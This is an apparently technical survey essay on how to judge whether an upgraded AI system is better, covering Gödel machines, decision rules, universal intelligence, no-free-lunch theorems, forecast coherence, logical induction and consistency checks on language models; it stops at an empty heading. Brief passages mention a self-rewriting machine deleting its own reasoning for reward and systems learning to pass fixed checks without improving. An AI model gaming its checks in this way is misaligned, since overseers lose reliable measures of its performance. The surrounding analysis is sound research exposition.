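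Leaving the software as it is includes everything the machine would otherwise do, such as finding a better candidate next week. The machine therefore cannot prove that it should take a small gain now if waiting would bring a larger one. This is the main idea of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If u can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, then a switch the machine has proved it should make now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Because u covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof also accounts for any further rewrites the candidate will make.

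"Global" here means that the theorem compares the candidate with what the existing searcher would find in the time left, not with the best program that could exist. An ideal planner doesn't count if the searcher would need a million years to find it. Consistency is also a weak condition, because axioms can be consistent and false. A machine with the wrong price of electricity in its reward axioms could prove that a wasteful program saves money without contradicting itself.

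Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can show that switching is better without calculating the utility of either option. Schmidhuber also imagines a robot with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. The robot can prove that it should set off now before it works out the details of the route.

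Another example in the same paper shows that higher utility need not mean better reasoning. In an environment that rewards repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This counts as an improvement because u measures the reward the software obtains in its environment, and the ability to reason adds no reward there.

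### Two worlds and two planners

A formal definition of "better" therefore exists, and it is complete once someone supplies u and the axioms. But we lack a utility function and a model of the environment that people would accept for tasks such as planning or giving advice. Schmidhuber takes both as given in his design.

Suppose that the developer of the assistant is choosing between two planners. In world A, trains usually run on time, and in world B they are often late. The old planner leaves generous gaps between connections and scores 6 in world A and 5 in world B. The new one fits more into a day and scores 9 and 3. If a is the probability of world A, the expected scores are

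old: 6a + 5(1 − a) = 5 + a
new: 9a + 3(1 − a) = 3 + 6a.

The new planner is better only if 3 + 6a > 5 + a, which means a > 0.4. A developer who sets the probability a to 0.5 can validly prove that the upgrade is an improvement, by 6 to 5.5, while one who sets it to 0.2 can validly prove that the upgrade is worse, by 4.2 to 5.2. If the axioms state only that a lies between 0.3 and 0.6, neither conclusion follows, and a Gödel machine would keep the old planner.

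The threshold also depends on the utilities. If the developer decides that a point in world B matters three times as much as one in world A, because late trains strand people overnight, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two decision rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best available option in each world, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The old planner falls 3 points short in world A and the new one falls 2 points short in world B, so minimax regret chooses the new planner.

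| Rule | Old planner | New planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a = 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | new |
| Expected utility with a = 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | old |
| Maximin (higher is better) | 5 | 3 | old |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | new |

Even without probabilities, the developer must still choose a rule. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret, but they point out that decision theory does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. Minimax regret is awkward for comparing upgrades because adding a third planner can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose a third planner becomes available that scores 1 in world A and 9 in world B. The largest shortfalls are now 4 for the old planner, 6 for the new one and 8 for the third. The old planner now wins, although neither its scores nor those of the new planner have changed.

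If the new planner scored 9 in world A and 5 in world B, it would be better than the old one in A and no worse in B. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates the other, and establishing this requires neither probabilities nor a rule for dealing with uncertainty. But dominance depends on which worlds are listed. A developer who forgot about late trains would list only world A, where even the planner that scores 9 and 3 dominates the old one.

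Dominitz and Manski argue that intelligence lies in choosing this list well, which means including the realistic possibilities without including so many that the decision maker wastes credible information. They acknowledge that this definition is still vague, because it depends on what counts as "credible" and "realistic". The developer therefore needs to validate the model of the environment as much as the utility function.

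### Universal intelligence

One way to avoid choosing a list of worlds is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
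- μ is now a single environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, possibly at random.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine", a general-purpose computer.

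Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting 10.

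The resulting order looks sensible for simple agents. A chess computer such as Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. An agent that only records which actions have led to rewards in which situations scores higher. An agent that remembers two steps instead of one generally does better still, and so does one that also plans two steps ahead. In one test environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect sixteen times as much on the way down, so an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb.

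Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building such a test is not straightforward.

A deeper problem is that K depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits. But K appears in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a change of 10 bits can alter that weight by a factor of about 1,000.

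A one-bit change in program length can reverse the ranking of the two planners. If the program for world A is no longer than the program for world B, world A gets at least half of their combined weight and the new planner wins. If it is one bit longer, world A gets a third and the old planner wins. These lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, and nothing about railways gives a reason to prefer a machine on which punctual trains take one bit fewer to describe.

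Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the dependence can be extreme. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ for a given reference machine. Suppose an environment gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. The weights can be chosen so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With weights chosen in a related way, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come as close as desired to the top score.

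They also proved that dominance is useless across all computable environments, because no upgrade that changes an agent's behaviour can be at least as good in every one. If the upgraded agent acts differently from the old one at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both agents to that point, then rewards the old agent's choice forever and gives the new agent nothing.

Allowing only natural reference machines would be the obvious fix, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt tried to give each machine a stable probability based on how short a program other machines need to imitate it, but no such probabilities exist. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine can imitate some standard machine with a short program, which still leaves the choice of standard machine open. Leike and Hutter also show how to build a machine that meets this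 requirement yet makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy for as long as that policy's expected reward stays above 0.001. Their machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, though an ordinary machine can need many more to imitate theirs.

These machines are deliberately perverse. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple. That seems plausible when one agent is far more capable than another. But an upgraded system is usually close in ability to the old one, better at some tasks and worse at others, and a modest change in how the tasks are weighted is most likely to affect the ranking in such cases.

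Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity deserves extra weight at all. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, though they accept simplicity as a reason to prefer one algorithm to another when it means less computation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends the weighting by arguing that, if a computer program generates the problem, it is reasonable to treat all programs alike, which gives shorter programs more weight. The argument doesn't settle which language the programs are written in.

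### No free lunch

Giving every problem the same weight, which might seem more neutral than favouring simple ones, makes no search or learning algorithm better than any other. The no-free-lunch theorems prove this, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

Suppose a planner can try two of three itineraries, each is either good or bad, and all eight possible combinations are equally likely. The planner will find at least one good itinerary in six of the eight, whichever it tries first and however it uses the result to choose the second. The first result doesn't help because each untried itinerary is good in half of the combinations that remain possible.

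The main assumptions of the theorem for search are that every function from options to scores is equally likely, that trying the same option twice counts as one try, and that performance depends only on the scores found, not on computing time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version. For a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the options always gives a function in the set. They conclude that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Real itineraries don't meet it, because two that differ by five minutes tend to be about equally good, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern.

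The theorems therefore don't rule out upgrades that are real improvements. Schmidhuber points out that the theorems concern a very special case, in reply to the objection that they rule out universal problem solvers. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* adds that a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on nearly random functions, which have no structure for any algorithm to use.

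Wolpert agrees that the uniform distribution doesn't describe the world. But knowing that the real distribution is not uniform isn't enough to determine which algorithm suits it. An algorithm's performance is the sum of its results on each problem, weighted by the probability of that problem. The expression 9a + 3(1 − a) for the new planner has this form, where 9 and 3 are facts about the planner and a is a fact about the world. Wolpert says that attempts to refute the theorems by weighting simple problems more heavily assume a particular distribution and then show that some algorithms do better under it.

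The same reasoning applies to the very common practice of keeping whichever system does best on data held back from training. Wolpert compares this with keeping whichever does worst. Across all possible problems, weighted by the size of the wins, choosing the worst performer does better on fresh cases as often as choosing the best. No scientist would choose the worst performer, and Wolpert considers that reasonable. Preferring the best must reflect some assumption about which problems the world contains, but no one has managed to state that assumption formally. A gate that uses held-out questions depends on the same assumption.

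### The best program for a given computer

The definition of AIXI, like the no-free-lunch theorem, takes no account of computing time. Yet a planner that finds the perfect route after the train has left is of little use. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard called bounded optimality that includes the computer in the definition:

l_opt = the program l, among all programs that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**),

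where V(l, M, **E**) = sum over environments E in **E** of p(E) · U(the history that results when M runs l in E).

Here U is the utility of a complete history of events, and p(E) is the probability of environment E. Classical "perfect rationality" requires the best possible actions, whether or not any program could compute them in time. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that the machine can run. There are finitely many such programs, so at least one always meets the standard.

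In Russell and Subramanian's examples, one decision rule takes 5 seconds and produces an answer worth 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and produces an answer worth 0.7. Replacing the faster rule with the slower one raises the value from 0.5 to 0.7 if the deadline is at 8 seconds, but lowers it to zero if the deadline is at 6 seconds. If the deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the faster rule has an expected value of 0.25, because it finishes in time half the time, and the slower one has an expected value of 0.21. A developer who looked only at the quality of finished answers would call the slower rule an upgrade in all three situations.

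In favourable cases, the definition leads to provable improvements. Russell and Subramanian analysed a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next arrives. The machine can run a quick rule first, then better ones if time allows. They showed how to construct the best sequence of rules for a known distribution of arrival times. At the most favourable arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware.

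They also removed part of the dependence on the environment. A program can run procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time, and keep the best answer so far. In their example, this program, on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well at every moment as one designed for the actual distribution of deadlines. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how much time pressure users will be under, if faster hardware is available and the program can tell when to stop. This works because time pressure changes when an answer is needed but doesn't change how answers rank from best to worst. The developer must still supply that ranking, along with the probabilities of different tasks.

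### Proof or observed performance

Even with an agreed utility function and environment model, a Gödel machine will not adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the improvement is useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent and sufficiently powerful system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine lacks the time to find many other proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

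Most progress in machine learning happens without such proofs. The image classifier that Wu and colleagues retrained is one example. Engineers try a change, measure the result and keep the change if the numbers are good.

Schmidhuber has a better defence than the comparison with humans. The machine can record what it observes as a theorem and reason about probabilities, so it can use test results as premises. Suppose its axioms state that test questions and future requests come from the same distribution. A large enough gain on the test, with suitable assumptions about chance, could then imply that switching has higher expected utility. The machine would have a proof and would accept much the same upgrades as the engineers. But the proof would depend on the axiom linking the test to future requests. If users began asking different questions, the proof would remain valid while its conclusion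 became false.

Schmidhuber also argues against relying on testing alone. The goal is reward over a whole lifetime, so measuring it directly would leave a machine time to test only one program. His earlier method handled this by undoing self-modifications that were not followed by faster accumulation of reward. Proof can in principle be much more powerful, because it can establish the consequences of a rewrite before they happen.

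In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2013) assume instead that the world is too complex and changeable to describe fully in advance, and that the system will always be short of time and knowledge. They therefore expect only a "best effort", not optimal behaviour. The system adds components as it learns and discards some that perform poorly, so observed performance plays the role of a Gödel machine's target theorem.

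The researchers tested the approach by having a system watch people conduct interviews about recycling and then take either role itself. In a simple version, with instructions to move objects around, it made no errors after watching for about two and a half minutes. In a harder version, with a vocabulary of 100 words, it needed about 20 hours, after which the researchers found no errors in recordings of its conversations. This is good evidence that the system had learned the task, but little evidence of how it would do on a different one. Observing performance also does not remove the need to define success, because the designers still gave the system its goals and initial knowledge.

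Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that today's self-improving systems have replaced the proof requirement with statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's design but evaluates changes to its code by benchmark scores.

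## Better as more coherent and more accurate belief

Definitions based on utility depend on what a system achieves, so they require a probability for every way the world might be. Other definitions depend only on what the system believes. Beliefs can conflict with each other whatever the world is like, and anyone can verify that removing the conflict is an improvement without a model of the environment.

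Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.95 that a train will be more than ten minutes late, and 0.55 that it will be late at all. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible worlds could produce all of them. These two are incoherent because a train that is more than ten minutes late is also late, so no distribution can make the first probability higher than the second.

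### Repairs that help in every possible world

To show that incoherence reduces accuracy, we measure accuracy with the Brier penalty. The penalty for a forecast x is (v − x)², where v is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. We add the penalties for all the statements, and a lower total is better. The table compares the assistant's forecasts with two coherent replacements.

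| What the train does | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten minutes late | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Up to ten minutes late | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| On time | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Each replacement has a lower penalty than the original in every row. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this always happens:

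- If a forecast f is incoherent, there is a coherent forecast g such that, for all possible worlds w: penalty(g, w) < penalty(f, w).
- If f is coherent, there is no other forecast g such that, for all possible worlds w: penalty(g, w) ≤ penalty(f, w).

The proof is easiest to see with a statement and its negation. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point in a square. The possible worlds are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that turns out to be true. A forecast of 0.6 for both statements lies off the line and has a penalty of 0.52 either way. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The path to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras the penalty falls by 0.02, to 0.50, whichever statement is true. With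 more statements, the line becomes a solid shape whose corners are the possible worlds, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape still brings it closer to every corner.

Coherence has a justification that does not depend on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces this justification to Joyce, who argued in 1998 that beliefs are better the closer they are to the truth. If so, it is irrational to hold beliefs when other beliefs are certain to be closer.

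A gate could use the theorem directly, accepting a new system only if its forecasts have a lower penalty than the old system's in every possible world. Any system it accepts is then more accurate than the old one, and nobody has to know which world is real. But once the old system is coherent, the gate rejects every change. It also cannot choose between the two replacements in the table, because 0.6 and 0.9 have a lower penalty if the train is slightly late, and 0.75 and 0.75 have a lower penalty otherwise. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how late the trains usually run.

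The gate can also reject the best repair of an incoherent system. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Easwaran and Fitelson, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The obvious repair is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3. The gate rejects this because it raises the penalty from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin lands tails. The coherent forecasts that lower the penalty whichever way the coin lands put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts the known chance. Given the 0.7 chance of heads, the rejected repair has an expected penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.465 for the nearest coherent forecast, which is 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails.

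The argument also assumes that forecasts don't affect what they describe. If thousands of people ask the assistant whether a train will be crowded, and many avoid it when the answer is yes, the answer changes the outcome. In such cases, an incoherent forecast may be more accurate than any coherent one.

### Which questions count

An upgraded system may have opinions on questions the old one never considered, which makes total penalties misleading. A system that gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation has a total penalty of 0.5. If it drops its opinion about the negation, the total falls to 0.25, though it has learned nothing. Taking the average penalty removes this problem, but a system can then get a perfect score by being certain of one trivial truth and having no other opinions. Philosophers have compared this difficulty to ranking populations of different sizes in ethics, and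 Pettigrew has proved a similar impossibility result.

A developer can avoid this by scoring both systems on one fixed list of questions, with more weight on the important ones. But how much a question matters may depend on what happens. The probability that the last ferry is full matters a great deal if the train is cancelled and hardly at all otherwise. Levinstein showed that if the weights depend on what happens, the argument for coherence fails.

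The Brier penalty also does not account for how close a wrong answer is to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one system is certain that it has two, and another gives 0.5 each to two and three. Over the statements "one", "two" and "three", the first system's penalty is 2 and the second's is 1.5. Oddie objects that the first system is closer to the truth despite its higher penalty. This matters in practice for a planner, because believing that a 60-minute journey takes 61 minutes does little harm, while believing that it takes three hours could ruin the day.

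### Why a forecaster prefers its own forecast

The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers every penalty that is continuous and strictly proper. A penalty s(v, x) is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes a statement to degree b always expects the lowest penalty from announcing exactly b. In symbols, for every b between 0 and 1,

b · s(1, x) + (1 − b) · s(0, x) is smallest at x = b and nowhere else.

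For the Brier penalty, the expected value works out as

b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x² = b(1 − b) + (x − b)².

A forecaster that reports its true belief b expects a penalty of b(1 − b), and reporting a different number x adds (x − b)² to that. A system that believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

Some natural measures lack this property. With the absolute error |v − x|, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 0.6, 0.47 from saying 0.65 and 0.40 from claiming certainty. Selecting upgrades by absolute error would therefore reward overconfidence.

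A strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts, but it also means a system cannot use its own beliefs to find forecasts better than its own. If the old assistant believes 0.7 and sees that the new one forecasts 0.9, it expects the new one to do worse. The new one expects a penalty of 0.09 for its own forecast and 0.13 for the old one's. Both calculations are correct, so expected accuracy gives no neutral way to choose between the two assistants.

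### The value of free evidence

The calculation applies only to forecasts that the system already knows, so the system can still expect to gain from changing its mind in response to new evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Myrvold later proved a version for accuracy, in which the system expects to be more accurate after looking if the penalty is strictly proper and there is some chance that the evidence will change its beliefs.

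Suppose the assistant's belief that a train will be late is 0.7, and it can read a report from the signalling centre. It gives a 75% chance that the report will raise its belief to 0.9 and a 25% chance that it will lower it to 0.1. Weighted by those chances, the two beliefs average 0.7, as they must if the assistant updates by the rules of probability. Its expected penalty would be 0.09 with either belief, so it expects a penalty of 0.09 if it reads the report and 0.21 if it doesn't.

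The general formula takes one line. If B is the belief that the system will have after seeing the evidence, then B averages b, and

average of B(1 − B) = b(1 − b) − variance of B.

The expected gain is the variance of the future belief, which is 0.12 here. A fixed forecast of 0.9 looks worse than 0.7, but planning to forecast 0.9 if the report is bad and 0.1 if it is good looks better, because the forecast then varies with the state of the railway.

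A system can therefore approve an upgrade by its own standards if the upgrade gives it access to more evidence, or hands the question to a system that has seen more. The approval depends on the old system's view of how reliable the evidence is. The improvement is also only expected, not guaranteed. In 2.5% of cases the report lowers the belief to 0.1 and the train is late anyway, which raises the penalty from 0.09 to 0.81. The evidence must also be free, or take little enough time and money to be worth getting.

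The same reasoning ought to justify thinking for longer. If the assistant gives a probability of 0.1 to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it expects a penalty of 0.09 now and zero once it has calculated the digit. But standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the reasoner must already be certain of it.

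A coherent reasoner by this standard knows every theorem and has nothing to learn from computation. Every real system is incoherent about mathematics, and the accuracy theorem implies only that a reasoner who already knew all the answers would be more accurate.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. The definition has four parts:

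- P_n(φ) is the probability that the reasoner gives to a mathematical statement φ on day n. It is also the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.
- D_n is the finite list of statements that some slow process of deduction has established by day n. The list only grows.
- W is a "world", an assignment of true or false to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with D_n and respects the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not".
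- T_n is a trader's set of orders on day n. The trader is a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Write W(T₁ + … + T_n) for what the trader's cash and shares are worth on day n if W is the true world. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and its possible winnings grow forever. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

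Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the statement has a proof, so the reasoner fails. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If "φ or ψ" has a proof, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every such process of deduction by describing a program. On day n, the program combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with price, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.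 Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the combined trader never gains more than a dollar, and no individual trader can gain without limit.

Much of what people want from mathematical judgement follows from this one criterion. A logical inductor's probabilities converge, and in the limit they are coherent. It also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

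P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

even if the proof of φ_n takes vastly longer than n days to find. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor comes to expect one of those outputs for each new input long before the run finishes. Its probabilities for the three outputs also come to add up to about 1, even while it has no idea which is right. For distant digits of π that no fast method can predict, it settles on about 10% for a 7.

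The logical induction criterion is one of the few precise accounts of good reasoning by a system with limited time to think. But its guarantees all concern the long run, not how well the reasoner does on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a reasoner's probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A logical inductor could set every probability to zero on day 23 and still qualify, because a trader betting against those probabilities can win only a limited amount in one day.

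The same theorem applies to improvements. If an upgrade made a reasoner's beliefs far more accurate for the next million days but had no effect on them after that, the reasoner would satisfy the criterion after the upgrade if and only if it did before. A developer therefore can't use the criterion to find out whether this year's version reasons better than last year's.

No program can calculate a general deadline either. Suppose one could calculate, for every statement and every probability level below 100%, a day by which the statement's probability would exceed that level if the statement were a theorem. Anyone could then decide whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching its probability. If the statement is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. Otherwise, its probability converges to less than 1, so it will eventually miss a deadline, which shows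 that no proof exists. Since no program can decide provability for every statement, the deadlines can't be calculated.

The researchers do not intend logical inductors for practical use and describe the running time as "abysmal". They compare the theory with idealised models of prediction that later inspired practical methods.

### Consistency checks on AI systems

A developer who cannot make a system coherent can still look for incoherence. A consistency check tests a rule of the form

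for all inputs x₁, x₂, …: if R(x₁, x₂, …), then S(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where f is the system, R is a relation between questions and S is the relation that must then hold between correct answers. For example, if x₂ is the negation of x₁, the two probabilities must add up to 1. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the method could work on systems that reason better than their examiners.

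Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, began with chess, where programs already played far better than people. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing about the game, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once Black had played it. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

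They also tested the language models of the time on 380 forecasting questions. The table gives the share of cases where the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
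| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The newer model was better on every rule, which suggests that consistency improves along with general ability. But improving one kind of consistency did not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

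These experiments did not establish whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules and questions about events that took place after the models' training. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a system gives a to a statement and c to its negation, the profit is

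−2 log( √(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c) ).

The profit is zero when a + c = 1. The researchers counted a violation when the profit reached 0.01, which is about the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, which they called one of the best reasoning models so far, broke the negation rule in more than half of cases.

They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, excluding forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. For all ten rules together, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlations were highest, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the conditional probability rule, which requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the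 news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

Consistency is a useful rough guide because it can be checked immediately, even for questions about 2028. But part of its correlation with accuracy arises because stronger models are better at both. A more direct test is to make one forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues did this by asking a small model, GPT-4o mini, several related questions and adjusting its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. The accuracy theorem guarantees a gain in every possible world, but only over the forecasts repaired together, and the gain can be tiny. Moving from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total penalty by 0.005.

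Some checks are easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies three of their rules, including the one for negation. By the same arithmetic, it satisfies four more. The three rules it breaks include the two whose violations best tracked inaccuracy, both of which concern conditional probabilities. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent model of the world. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks, since a system trained on a fixed set could learn to pass it without forecasting any better.

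A perfectly consistent model of the world can still be wrong. Suppose the old assistant calculates every probability from a single distribution, based on years when 2% of trains were late. Its answers obey the laws of probability, so it passes every consistency check. Then engineering works make 40% of trains late. The old assistant still gives 0.02 for "the train will be late" and 0.98 for "the train will be on time", and its average total penalty on the two statements is about 0.77. A new version based on recent figures gives 0.4 and 0.5, which breaks the negation rule, but its average penalty is only 0.49. Repairing its forecasts to 0.45 and 0.55 would lower the penalty to 0.485. But a gate that required each new version to be at least as consistent as the last would reject the new assistant and keep the less accurate old one.

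## "Understands more" as knowing what another system knows

A new assistant might count as understanding more than the old one if it knows everything the old one knows and more. This test compares the two systems directly, so it might not require anyone to choose a goal. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the best-known version, which compares sources of information, in the early 1950s.

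### Blackwell's order

A source P gives each signal ω a probability P(ω | θ) that depends on the state of the world θ. In Blackwell's order, P ranks at least as high as another source Q if every decision-maker can do at least as well with P as with Q, whatever they are deciding and whatever they want. Nobody could check this one decision at a time. But Blackwell proved it equivalent to a condition on the two sources alone, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out. There must be a rule g that turns P's signals, possibly at random, into Q's signals ξ:

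for all θ and ξ: Q(ξ | θ) = sum over ω of g(ξ | ω) · P(ω | θ).

Q is then a "garbling" of P. For example, suppose a sensor that reports whether a train is late is right 90% of the time, both when the train is late and when it isn't. Reversing one report in eight at random gives a sensor that is right 80% of the time, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The owner of the better sensor can imitate the worse one, and so never needs to do worse. The harder half of the theorem is that if no such rule exists, Q is better than P for at least one decision.

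Many pairs of systems cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a train is equally likely to be on time, slightly late or very late. One service reports only whether it is late at all, and another reports only whether it is very late. A passenger wondering whether there is time to buy a coffee needs the first service, and a passenger with a ten-minute connection needs the second. With the wrong service, either passenger can guess right only two times in three. No reprocessing can separate states that produce the same signal, and *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that there could always be a decision that depends on that distinction.

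An upgrade can easily leave the old and new systems unranked by Blackwell's order. Suppose half of all trains are late. The old assistant warns about only half of the late ones but never gives a false alarm, so it is right 75% of the time. The new one is right about 90% of late trains and 90% of punctual ones, so one in ten of its warnings is false. A user who gains 1 by acting on a true warning and loses 20 by acting on a false one should ignore the new assistant and listen to the old one. A gate based on Blackwell's order would reject this upgrade, although most users would probably welcome it.

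*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and proposes a more permissive one. The Lehmann order, which *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares with Blackwell's, covers only decisions in which higher actions are worth more in higher states, such as how much spare time to allow for a delay. It ranks more pairs, but someone has to judge that these are the decisions that matter, which is part of choosing a goal.

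Blackwell's order also ignores how much computation reasoning takes. It ranks a source that reports two large prime numbers equal to one that reports only their product, because each report determines the other. In practice, multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can take longer than the user has. Similarly, a railway's raw records rank at least as high as any analysis of them, since the analysis is a garbling of the records. The order measures what an ideal reasoner could extract from a source, but an upgrade to reasoning is supposed to improve how well the system itself extracts it.

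### When to let a successor decide

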